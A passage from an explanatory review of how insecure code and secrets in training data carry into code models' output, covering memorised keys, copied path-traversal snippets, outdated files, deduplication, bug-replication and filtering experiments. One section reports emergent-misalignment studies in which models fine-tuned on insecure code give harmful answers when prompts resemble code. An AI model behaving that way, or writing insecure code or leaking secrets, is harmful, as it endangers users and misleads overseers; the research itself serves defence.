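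Other models do accidentally disclose keys. Yang and colleagues found 25 keys in CodeParrot's 20,000 unprompted outputs that also appeared in its training data. They also found that StarCoder, StarCoder2's predecessor, reproduced a block of text in which a placeholder had replaced the email address but the cryptocurrency addresses were unchanged. StarCoder's developers had filtered email addresses, but their filter did not catch the format of the cryptocurrency addresses.

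*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) shows that code models produce both genuine secrets and fake ones in the right format, so researchers have to check each string that looks like a key against a known source. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering credentials from three deployed commercial systems, so the risk is not confined to small open models.

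These results are fairly reassuring about accidental disclosure of the warehouse key, but less reassuring about a determined attacker. A model is unlikely to memorise a key that appears only once in its training data, but memorisation becomes more likely if other programmers copy the script.

### How an insecure snippet multiplies

Programmers constantly copy code by forking projects, pasting answers from forums, following tutorials and "vendoring" libraries, which means placing a copy of a library's source code inside their own project. If the library's maintainers later fix a flaw, the vendored copies stay vulnerable until somebody updates them. A larger crawl of public code therefore includes more copies of code that an earlier crawl already contained, so the second premise of the dilution argument can fail even for an exact snippet.

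Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced the spread of one example, a short piece of JavaScript that serves files from a folder over the web. The program joins the folder's location to whatever path the visitor requests, so a request containing `../` can read private files outside the folder. This vulnerability is called path traversal (CWE-22).

The oldest copy they found dates from 2010, on GitHub's site for sharing snippets. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted the code was safe. Browsers remove the `../` before sending a request, so a programmer who tested the attack in a browser would have seen it fail. By 2015 the code had reached the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, on a page with over 758,000 views, and Mozilla's developer documentation, which fixed it in 2022. The code also appeared in several programming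 courses.

Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for projects with the relevant keywords, ran the suspicious ones and attacked them automatically, breaking into 1,756. The true number of exploitable projects is probably much higher, because GitHub limits search results and many projects would not run. They also left out forks, and the most popular project in their collection had more than 5,200.

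Akhoundali and colleagues then asked popular chatbots of the time, including GPT-3.5, to write a file server without outside libraries. Of 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable. The chatbots may have learned the flaw from the projects, the tutorials or both, but the researchers could not separate these sources. They also had no reference model, so some chatbots may have made the mistake independently, as the original programmer did. Whatever the cause, this pattern is common enough that adding more of the same public code would be unlikely to dilute it.

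### Old versions and missing fixes

Copies also preserve flaws that programmers have already fixed. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus compared The Stack v2 with an archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. For each file in the dataset, they checked whether any project had later changed that exact version, and whether the description of the change contained words such as "fix" or "bug". They also looked for CVE numbers, which identify individual known vulnerabilities (a CWE number identifies a type of weakness). Most of their percentages come from a random sample of 1 in 128.

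| | Full dataset | Smaller, cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 583 million | 87 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those updated by a likely bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of those fixes that mention a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Multiplying the middle rows shows that about 1.5% of the cleaned version, or 1.3 million files, had a later bug fix that is not in the dataset. Half of the updates dated from before about June 2020, even though the dataset came out in 2024.

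Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the whole cleaned version for known vulnerabilities and found 19,944 files whose newer versions fixed one of 6,947 CVEs. That is roughly one file in 4,400, but it is weak evidence that harmful examples are rare, because the search could find only flaws that somebody had discovered, fixed and mentioned by CVE number. It would miss nearly all the concatenated queries in small projects. It can also overcount, because a change that mentions a CVE may touch files that were never vulnerable, and 3 of the 20 changes they checked by hand were not clearly bug fixes. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether the outdated files make a model's code less secure.

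Newer training sets may contain many more old versions of code, because some model developers now train on a project's history as well as its latest state. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured 306 public repositories and found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. In 25 mature projects, the figure was 89. Most edits change only a few lines of a file, so a vulnerable function reappears in every version until someone repairs it.

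### What deduplication removes

Developers remove many of these copies before training, either by dropping identical files (exact deduplication) or by keeping one file from each group of similar files (near-deduplication). Chopra found that exact deduplication removed none of the repetition in a project's history, because every version differs slightly from the others. Near-deduplication reduced the 19 copies to about two.

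But deduplication often keeps an old version of a file. The widely used program that Chopra tested keeps whichever version it reads first. When the versions were in an effectively random order, it kept the current version of only 40% to 52% of files. Suppose a file has 30 versions, with a flaw that was present from the start and fixed in the 22nd. If the program groups all 30 as duplicates and keeps one at random, it has a 70% chance of keeping a vulnerable version. Sorting the files from newest to oldest before deduplication raised the share of current versions to 94% with almost no extra computation. Chopra did not train models on the deduplicated files, so the effect on generated code is unknown.

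Comparing whole files also leaves repeated passages in place. If two unrelated 300-line files contain the same 30-line function, they share only about 5% of their combined text, far below the 70% overlap required for a match in The Stack v2. The comparison would therefore miss a function that programmers paste into thousands of different programs.

This may be why the measured effect of deduplication on memorisation is mixed. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which deduplication effectively reduced memorisation. But Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared two sets of Pythia models, one trained on deduplicated data, and found almost no difference. The largest models completed 73% of English test passages without deduplication and 72% with it. Pythia's developers had trained the deduplicated set for one and a half passes over its smaller corpus to keep the total tokens the same, which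 reintroduced some repetition. CodeParrot's developers had also removed identical files, but Yang and colleagues still found tens of thousands of memorised snippets.

Meeus and colleagues compared copied text with copied logic. Python functions that OLMo-3 reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data, against 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced in different wording had few near-copies, but the data contained an average of 83 programs with similar meaning and different wording, against 14 for functions it did not reproduce. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier point that ordinary deduplication removes copied snippets and leaves patterns.

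They also suggest deduplicating by meaning. That could reduce the number of insecure examples without reducing their share of the code for a given task. For example, a tool might group ten functions that look up a customer, four with concatenated queries and six with parameterised ones, and keep one at random. That function would have a 40% chance of being insecure, the same as the insecure share of the original ten.

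## Comparisons of buggy and fixed versions of the same code

When a programmer fixes a bug, the project's history keeps both the buggy and the fixed line, with the same code above each. Researchers can give a model that shared code and see which version it writes. If models only reproduced their training data, the result would depend on which version the data contained. If they have learned a general tendency to write such bugs, they should also write bugs that were never in the data.

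Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, give an example from a Java program that handles two objects, `p1` and `p2`:

```java
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);   // original bug
iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null);   // later fix
```

Given the code above this line, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the bug.

### Copilot and 153 known vulnerabilities

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, ran this kind of test on 153 real vulnerabilities, published between 2017 and 2019, in C and C++ projects. For each one, they deleted the flawed lines and everything below them, then accepted Copilot's top suggestion. The suggestion exactly matched the original flawed code in 35 cases and the fix in 31. Three programmers, who did not know which version was which, then judged the remaining suggestions. Overall,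 Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%), wrote the fix in 39 (25.5%) and did neither in 63 (41.2%).

The vulnerable version's lead of 51 to 39 could be chance, since 90 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their comparison favours Copilot because they chose only places where a human had made a mistake, which set the human failure rate at 100%. They also did not check whether the other 63 suggestions contained new flaws.

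Copilot's results varied with the type of flaw. It never wrote the fix for flaws classed as improper input validation (CWE-20), but it wrote the fix more often than the flaw for integer overflows and null pointers. In one of the validation examples, the fix adds a line, and Copilot repeated the flaw by skipping that line and writing the next statement. A model can leave out a check like this without having memorised the file.

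Copilot wrote the fix for 16% of the vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 41% of those from 2019. It wrote the vulnerable code for 31% and 34%, so the share of suggestions that matched neither version fell as the share of fixes rose. These results don't show that Copilot is more likely to write vulnerable code for older flaws, as the paper's abstract says.

Asare and colleagues doubt that copying explains the matches, because GitHub had reported that Copilot copied passages of more than 150 characters only about 1% of the time. But that figure describes Copilot's suggestions in general, while the study's prompts contained the original file up to the flaw, which makes them much more like an extraction test. Nobody outside the company could settle the question without access to Copilot's training data.

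### Simple bugs in Java

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, ran a much larger test with ordinary bugs. They started with a public collection of 63,923 bug fixes from 1,000 popular Java projects. Each fix changes a single statement in one of 16 ways, such as replacing a variable name or calling a different method. They removed duplicates, as well as fixes that came with other changes, because those changes might have given away the answer. This left 16,899 pairs. They had nine models complete every prompt once and counted the completions that matched the bug or the fix exactly, ignoring whitespace. The table shows five of the models, including the larger version of Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot at the time.

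| Model | Wrote the bug | Wrote the fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder 160M | 3,429 | 1,635 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder 2.6B | 3,924 | 2,096 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen 350M | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen 16B | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 |
| Codex Davinci | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |

All nine models wrote the bug more often than the fix. The largest CodeGen model wrote 72% more fixes than the smallest, but also 16% more bugs.

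The collection contains only places where a programmer made a mistake that somebody later noticed, and bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines. These ratios therefore do not mean that the models write two bugs for every correct line. In each case the programmer wrote the bug after the same preceding code that the model sees, so a model that is good at predicting what programmers write will often write it too.

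Guo and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs, and on ordinary lines of similar structure. GPT-3.5 wrote exactly the right line for 45% of the ordinary lines but only 23% of the lines that had once contained a bug. For another 17% of the once-buggy lines, it wrote the original bug. It therefore matched one of the two human versions 40% of the time, not far below its rate on ordinary lines.

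In Guo and colleagues' test on Defects4J, GPT-4o's output exactly matched the original bug 152 times and the fix 151 times. They take such matches as a sign of memorisation, but they didn't check any training data. Defects4J is also a poor fit for this question because it is public and contains the buggy and fixed code for every bug, so a model may have trained on both. Ramos, Mamede and colleagues (2024) describe a growing concern among software engineers that bug benchmarks may not reliably reflect model performance.

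Changing only the prompt can shift the balance between bugs and fixes. When Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically written comment above the missing statement, Codex Davinci wrote 5,149 fixes instead of 2,267. It also wrote more bugs, 5,329 instead of 4,452, but the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.96 to 1.03. These comments were generated from the fixed code, so some may have hinted at the answer. Comments generated from the buggy code still lowered Codex's ratio to about 1.56, though they raised it for most of the smaller models. So Codex could produce many fixes that it did not write by default.

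Jesse and colleagues also found that the bugs Codex repeated had survived for a median of 265 commits (saved changes to a project), compared with 106 for the cases where it wrote the fix. A bug that survives longer has more chances to end up in a training corpus. But programmers had fixed every bug in the collection by February 2019, before OpenAI gathered Codex's training data, so Jesse and colleagues expected that data to contain mostly the fixed versions. They could not check, because the training data was not public for any of the models they tested.

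### Which version the training data contained

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) made that check for newer models. They searched The Stack v2, the training corpus of StarCoder2, for the buggy and fixed versions in the same 16,899 pairs.

The corpus is 68 terabytes, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Data Portraits, a tool that reduces it to a 90-gigabyte index. The tool cuts each file into consecutive runs of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stores a short fingerprint of every run. To look up a passage, it checks each 50-character stretch against the index. A passage of 99 characters that appears in the corpus must contain at least one complete run, wherever the cuts fell (50 + 50 − 1 = 99). They therefore padded shorter statements to 99 characters with the surrounding code.

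| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

Jesse and colleagues had guessed right about the balance of bugs and fixes, at least for this corpus, which contained the fix for 27% of the pairs and the bug for 19%. Bugs that had lasted longer were also more likely to be in the corpus.

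The test misses a version whose surrounding code has changed, because the padding no longer matches. It can also find a match for a version that is absent. The stated rate of accidental matches is 0.1%, but a 99-character passage contains 50 stretches to look up. If the rate applies to each lookup, about 5% of absent passages would match by accident, which is a lot for a group that makes up only 7% of the pairs.

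Another problem is that a match covers only 50 of the 99 characters. This always includes at least half of the statement in the middle, but `p1` and `p2` differ by one character, which may be in the other half. In that case, a corpus with only one version would appear to contain both. Some pairs are therefore probably in the wrong group, which should make the groups look more alike than they are.

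### What the models wrote

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested StarCoder2 in three sizes, an earlier and smaller Mellum model from JetBrains (4 billion parameters), and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face (3 billion). All had trained on code from The Stack v2, and Mellum and SmolLM3 had also trained on other data. The researchers gave each model up to 2,048 tokens of the code above the bug and had it write five completions. They recorded whether any of the five matched the bug exactly, and whether any matched the fix.

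The models wrote the bug more often than the fix, whether the corpus contained only the bug, only the fix, both or neither. Completions with the bug and no fix were most common when the corpus contained only the bug, and least common when it contained neither version. For StarCoder2, they were about as common with both versions in the corpus as with only the bug. Having only the fix in the corpus made StarCoder2 write modestly more fixes, but made little or no difference to SmolLM3.

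The training data does matter, as one would expect if models memorise particular mistakes, but models also repeated bugs that the search had not found in the corpus. They wrote the bug more often than the fix even for pairs where the search found only the fix. In those pairs, the one passage in the corpus that matches the prompt continues correctly, so the share in context for that passage is 100% in favour of the fix, and a model that had memorised it would write the fix. The models seem to have learned these mistakes as general patterns from other code that resembles the prompt.

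This limits what dilution could achieve. If a larger corpus made a model forget all these buggy files, the model should write those bugs about as often as it writes bugs from the group with neither version, where bugs still outnumbered fixes.

The groups also differ in ways that are unrelated to memorisation. Bugs found without their fixes had survived about three times as many commits as bugs in the group with neither version, so they probably come from larger and older projects. They may also be more natural mistakes, which programmers overlook and any model would tend to make. Running the same prompts through a model that had never trained on The Stack v2 would show how much of the difference between the groups these other factors explain.

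Al-Kaswan and colleagues also did not compare pairs by how many copies of each version the corpus contained. Some snippets appeared dozens or hundreds of times, but the researchers grouped pairs only by which versions were present. The experiment therefore can't show whether a mistake is more likely to persist if the corpus contains a hundred copies of it rather than one.

### Why a model can rate the fix higher and still write the bug

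Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave the two versions. There are several ways to combine a statement's token probabilities into one score, so they tried seven measures and counted how often the fix scored better on each. The table shows StarCoder2-7B's results for three of these measures.

| Measure | Only the fix in corpus | Both | Neither | Only the bug |
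|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 68% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Geometric mean | 62% | 51% | 57% | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 49% | 54% | 38% |

When only the bug was in the corpus, each model still favoured the fix in 77% to 79% of pairs by lowest token probability, but StarCoder2-7B favoured the bug by either average.

An invented example shows how different measures can rank a bug and its fix differently. A model gives the four tokens of a buggy statement the probabilities 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.15, and the four tokens of the fix 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The fix has the higher minimum (0.2 against 0.15), but the bug has the higher arithmetic mean (0.69 against 0.58). The chance that the model writes a whole statement is the product of its token probabilities, which is 0.097 for the bug and 0.069 for the fix, so the model would write the bug about 1.4 times as often as the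 fix.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues interpret their results as a gap between what a model has learned and what it writes, in which the fix is more probable inside the model but sampling produces the bug. The example suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gap, which is that the lowest probability depends on a single token, while the output depends on all of them. This measure also favours the fix most strongly when the corpus contained only the bug, which is odd if it reflects learned correctness.

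The lowest-probability measure may not apply to many of the pairs. For bugs that consist of a wrong number, the reported comparison for Mellum covers 118 pairs by geometric mean but only 35 by lowest probability. The missing pairs are probably ties, because the two versions often begin with the same tokens and get the same score if the least likely token is among them.

The geometric mean better reflects what the model writes, because it is the product of the token probabilities adjusted for the statement's length. On this measure, StarCoder2-7B scored the fix higher in 57% of pairs when the corpus contained neither version. That figure was 13 percentage points lower when the corpus contained only the bug and 5 points higher when it contained only the fix. Having the bug in the corpus also made more difference to the model's completions than having the fix.

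A model could assign a higher probability to the fix in 57% of those pairs and yet write the bug more often. This may be because the percentage gives every pair equal weight, including pairs where both versions are so unlikely that neither would appear in five attempts. The completions reflect only the pairs where at least one version is fairly likely, and the bugs in those pairs may be the most natural human mistakes.

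The figures for Mellum need some caution because at least one of them must be wrong. Perplexity, another of the seven measures, is one divided by the geometric mean, so the same version should always come out as more likely under both. For pairs with only the bug in the corpus, however, the paper reports that Mellum rated the fix as more likely 58% of the time by perplexity and 47% by geometric mean.

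For security testing, the practical consequence is that a favourable likelihood score is no substitute for generating code and checking it.

### Mistakes that follow the data and mistakes that don't

The effect of the training data varied with the type of bug. For wrong numbers, Mellum's preference by geometric mean followed the corpus closely. It favoured the fix by 87 pairs to 31 when the corpus contained only the fix, and the bug by 102 to 56 when it contained only the bug. For wrong operators, all the models favoured the fix whichever version the corpus contained. For errors in unary operators (such as the "not" that reverses a condition), they favoured the bug even when the corpus contained only the fix, in Mellum's case by 18 pairs to 5.

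A plausible explanation is that a model often can't work out a number, such as a project's time limit, from the surrounding code, so it relies more on having memorised the right file, as with the warehouse key. The choice of operator follows from logic that recurs in thousands of programs, so one file makes little difference. If this is right, dilution should weaken the memorisation of wrong numbers much more than that of wrong operators. However, the groups are small, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

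### SmolLM3 after 11 trillion tokens

The most direct evidence for dilution in these experiments is that SmolLM3 reproduced fewer of the Java lines than StarCoder2 did, as the dilution argument predicts. SmolLM3 trained on about 11 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, or roughly 3,700 tokens per parameter, far more than Bordt and colleagues' small model needed to forget its test questions.

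Model size is unlikely to be the reason, because the three StarCoder2 models, one of which also has 3 billion parameters, gave similar results to one another. But much of SmolLM3's training data was not code, so it may be worse at predicting Java. Its matches were also rare for pairs with neither version in the corpus, which forgetting cannot explain.

A fairer test is to compare pairs within each model. If dilution had weakened SmolLM3's memory of particular bugs, having a bug in the corpus should affect SmolLM3 less than StarCoder2. By geometric mean, the effect was almost the same. SmolLM3 preferred the fix in 56% of pairs when the corpus contained neither version and in 44% when it contained only the bug, a drop of 12 points, compared with 13 for StarCoder2-7B. The small benefit of having only the fix in the corpus did disappear, as SmolLM3 preferred the fix in 54% of those pairs.

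The 12-point drop may reflect the kind of project these bugs come from and have little to do with memorisation. If so, it would persist however much the insecure code was diluted, and the comparison would be weak evidence about forgetting. But the comparison does not support the idea that 11 trillion tokens had removed the models' bias towards these bugs.

The StarCoder2 models provide another rough comparison. The two smaller models were trained on code in 17 programming languages and the largest on code in more than 600, yet their preferences between buggy and fixed code hardly differed. This fits the theoretical point that adding unrelated data does not change the share of insecure code in a given context, although the largest model also had more capacity.

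Whether any of this holds for security flaws is still an open question. A wrong variable name is usually not a vulnerability, and Asare and colleagues tested vulnerabilities but could not see the training data. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using the outdated vulnerable files that Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack v2. They could prompt StarCoder2 with the code above each flaw, count the copies of the vulnerable and fixed versions in the corpus, and see which version the model writes.

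## Experiments that change the insecure code in training

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparisons in which several things differ at once. A cleaner test is to train two copies of one model on data that differ only in the amount of insecure code, then give both copies the same programming tasks. If one copy writes more insecure code, the training data is the likely cause.

Pretraining a good model twice is expensive, so researchers usually fine-tune two copies of a finished model instead. Both copies have already learned from a large amount of public code before the experiment starts. These experiments show whether a model's output changes with the share of insecure code in its data, and which share matters. They don't test dilution directly, because they change the content of the data more than the amount.

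### Training on filtered code

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) began with 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with descriptions. They scanned the functions with Bandit, a static analyser, which looks for known bad patterns in code without running it. Bandit flagged 6,965 functions, about 6%, and removing them left 106,846. Xia and Alalfi fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, a small and fairly old code model, on the full set and another on the filtered set. They then gave both copies five tasks that invite security mistakes, such as encrypting a string or running a shell command.

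On three of the tasks, neither copy wrote usable code. One attempt at running a shell command repeated the same two-line check 54 times. Both copies read data from a file correctly and safely. They differed in security only on the database task. The copy trained on the full set pasted the username into the query, while the other used placeholders, as in a parameterised query. Neither query would have worked without corrections.

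Xia and Alalfi ran each task three times, but the answers never changed, so the experiment amounts to five comparisons, only one of which showed a difference. They reasonably call the evidence weak. It is consistent with filtering being helpful, but a difference on one task could easily be due to chance.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran a similar experiment on a far larger scale. They scanned 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack with Semgrep, another static analyser, using 686 rules, of which 582 concern security. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and another 0.84% had syntax errors. Improta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, an open code model, on all the functions and another on the 4.16 million left after they removed both groups. Each copy wrote 551,641 functions from descriptions, and Semgrep scanned the results.

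| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Flagged issues of all kinds | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Flagged security issues (approximate) | 5,100 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. The small difference between the two fine-tuned copies' scores on it could be due to chance, so filtering did not clearly reduce correctness.

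The headline result is the fall from 5.85% to 2.16%, but most of the flagged issues have little to do with security. Missing parentheses after a function's name are a common example. The third row of the table is the total number of issues multiplied by the share that concerned security. Security issues fell by about 45%, compared with 69% for all issues.

About 2,800 security issues remained, although the filtered data contained none that Semgrep could recognise. Semgrep detected the remaining issues, so its blind spots can't explain them. The most likely source is pretraining, since the model wrote about as many security issues before fine-tuning as it did after fine-tuning on the unfiltered functions. The model may also have made some mistakes of its own. Improta and colleagues found that it often wrote pointless `if` statements, which are rare in human code.

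Removing the insecure functions from the fine-tuning data nearly halved the number of security issues, yet it barely changed the share of insecure code in all the data the model had trained on. DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining data had 2 trillion tokens, and the fine-tuning data had at most 4.5 billion, less than a quarter of one percent of that. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that output depends on the overall share of insecure code. The data that a model trains on last seems to have a disproportionate influence, as the experiments on forgetting would predict.

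The main weakness of the experiment is that Semgrep was used both to filter the training data and to check the models' code. A model trained without the patterns that Semgrep recognises will write fewer of them, but it may write other kinds of flaw as often as before. Improta and colleagues checked 400 flagged issues by hand and confirmed 97.75% of them, so false alarms are an unlikely explanation, but this check doesn't show how much Semgrep missed. Some correct flags may also matter little in practice. In one of their examples, the first copy hashes a vehicle listing's ID with MD5, which is unsafe for signatures, and the filtered copy uses the stronger SHA-256. It isn't obvious that anyone could exploit the MD5 version.

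Filtering can still change the share of insecure code in a given context much more efficiently than adding data can. In the earlier example, 4,000 of 10,000 query files concatenate their queries. A filter that removed 3,000 of those would leave 1,000 insecure files out of 7,000, or 14%. To reach 14% without removing anything, a developer would have to add 18,000 files, all with parameterised queries.

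### Fine-tuning on vulnerable code

Researchers have also done the opposite and added vulnerable code. Improta and colleagues describe a small study in which Cotroneo and colleagues varied the percentage of vulnerable functions in fine-tuning sets of fewer than 700 examples. Vulnerable output increased more than proportionally with that percentage. However, the sets were artificial and meant to simulate an attack.

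The results at first seem different for ordinary public code. In the fine-tuning test mentioned earlier, Tran and colleagues used CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, to find vulnerable files among 6 million from The Stack. After fine-tuning, they measured how often models produced vulnerable code when filling in a missing function. They conclude that this kind of training does not greatly increase vulnerable output for some dangerous weaknesses, and name operating-system command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser) and SQL injection.

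Their numbers support a much narrower conclusion. They found too few vulnerable files to fine-tune for command injection, and they give no fine-tuned result for SQL injection. Cross-site scripting stayed rare, but it rose from 0.5% to 2.3%. Path traversal rose from 3.5% to 14.2%, and improper input validation from 3.4% to 38.2%. Vulnerable output became at least four times as common for every weakness they could test.

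The figure for cross-site scripting may also be low because few prompts gave the model an opportunity to produce it. The prompts came from programs with a randomly chosen function removed, and few functions build web pages. Many more accept input that they could fail to check. A model could learn an insecure pattern thoroughly and still rarely produce it in a test like this.

Fine-tuning can make code less secure even when the new data contains no code. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on public internet comments. They scanned the models' solutions to HumanEval problems. Flagged problems rose by 16% in relative terms after training on ordinary comments and by 34% after hostile ones, while the models solved at least as many problems as before. The coding model got worse by 9.5% on average and the general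 one by 27.3%.

This is a rough measure of security, because HumanEval's short puzzles offer few chances for a serious vulnerability and one of the two scanners, Pylint, mostly checks general code quality. The result is still some evidence against the idea that unrelated text dilutes insecure habits. It also means that a change in security after fine-tuning need not come from insecure examples. Experiments on filtering therefore need a second copy of the model fine-tuned on unfiltered data, because a comparison with the original model would mix the effect of filtering with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Xia and Alalfi included such a copy, as did Improta and colleagues.

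### Vulnerable code in the prompt

Another experiment takes less computation because it varies the code in the model's prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues chose 200 vulnerable functions, covering 75 types of weakness, from a public collection of C and C++ code. They showed six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, either the vulnerable function or its repaired version. They used the same instructions for both versions, and tested variants ranging from loosely imitating the style to copying the pattern exactly.

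The vulnerable examples raised the rate of vulnerabilities by only 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The baseline rate was 45%, so the models often wrote vulnerable code whichever version they were given. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single vulnerable example in the prompt doesn't lead models to write vulnerable code, and that a secure example doesn't prevent it. If they are right, the models learned most of these flaws in training.

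The evidence for "no effect" is weaker than it sounds. For the average model, about 48 functions led to a vulnerability only when the prompt contained the vulnerable version, and about 31 only when it contained the repaired one. Wu and colleagues describe this as symmetrical, but the totals across six models are 287 and 187. They used Fisher's exact test, which is meant for separate groups, although the same 200 functions appear in both, and ignoring this pairing can hide a real difference. The averages also imply a gap of about 8 percentage points between the two kinds of prompt, larger than any they report. They sometimes write that models "detected" vulnerabilities where they seem to mean "reproduced".

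A small effect of the prompt would not be surprising, because a vulnerable function often differs from its repaired version by only a line or two, which makes the two prompts nearly identical. The experiment therefore can't rule out the stronger natural triggers suggested earlier, such as importing an old library, which would change the kind of code the prompt resembles.

### How large a fraction is needed

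Some of the best data on the fraction of insecure code in training comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the usual experiment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, all answered with vulnerable code, makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

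Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code examples mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and varied the insecure share from 0% to 100%. They asked each model the same general questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

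| Insecure share of fine-tuning data | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data helped much less in tests that used the coding format than in tests that didn't. Without the format, the conversations appeared to solve the problem even when they made up only a tenth of the data. With it, cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by less than 3 percentage points. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment.

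We would expect this result from the distinction between share and share in context. The added data was general conversation, so almost every coding example in the mixture was insecure, whether insecure code made up 5% of the data or 90%. The experiment did not include secure answers to similar coding requests, which would have lowered the share in context. Such answers might also have tied the insecure code more closely to its cue, since Clarke and colleagues found that similar clean data can have this effect on a behaviour.

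Adding the clean data afterwards did not solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. These models could pass the plain test but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code.

All of these percentages are based on harmful answers to general questions, and the share of insecure code needed to make a model write insecure code may be different. Fine-tuning also happens after pretraining, so a 5% share of insecure code in fine-tuning data is not comparable with a 5% share in a pretraining corpus.

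### What a little security training changes

A little good data late in training should have a large effect if a little bad data can. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a training set of only 2,500 tasks. The researchers created the tasks by having another model, DeepSeek-R1, repair real vulnerable code, then checked the repairs with CodeQL and a manual audit of samples.

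They first fine-tuned existing models to find and repair vulnerabilities. In a second stage, the models wrote code themselves and learned from rewards. Normally a reward covers a whole program, so the model gets little information about which part was good or bad. Quan and colleagues gave each token its own reward:

token reward = ordinary reward + bonus for a security-related token − penalty ÷ number of tokens

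Tokens earn the bonus if a "teacher" model classifies them as part of a secure implementation. The penalty applies only if the teacher detects a vulnerability in the program, and it depends on the number and severity of the flaws.

| Test (higher is better) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, before | After | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: secure | 75.9% | 88.7% | 57.4% | 86.7% |
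| CyberSecEval: secure | 61.9% | 74.8% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| CWEval, C and C++: secure and correct | 28.9% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 32.7% |
| HumanEval Pro: correct | 65.9% | 69.5% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

On CodeLMSec, the insecure share of Qwen's output fell from 24.1% to 11.3%, and general coding ability did not decline. Fine-tuning alone had already brought the secure share to about 86%. The CodeLMSec result calls for the same caution as the filtering experiments, because the benchmark finds vulnerabilities with CodeQL, which the researchers had also used to check their training data. The smaller gain on CWEval is more convincing because that benchmark runs the generated code to test whether it works and is secure.

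A set of 2,500 tasks is far too small to change the share of insecure code in everything a model has been trained on. These models must already have been able to write much of the secure code, and the extra training made them more likely to do so. Qwen still wrote insecure code in a quarter of the CyberSecEval tests, so the extra training did not remove the insecure patterns.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compares fine-tuning with three ways of rewording the prompt, using five models and ten partly written programs in each of four languages. All four methods eliminated SQL injection. Rewording a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that stops concatenating queries when the prompt changes can still concatenate them. The new prompt makes parameterised queries more probable.

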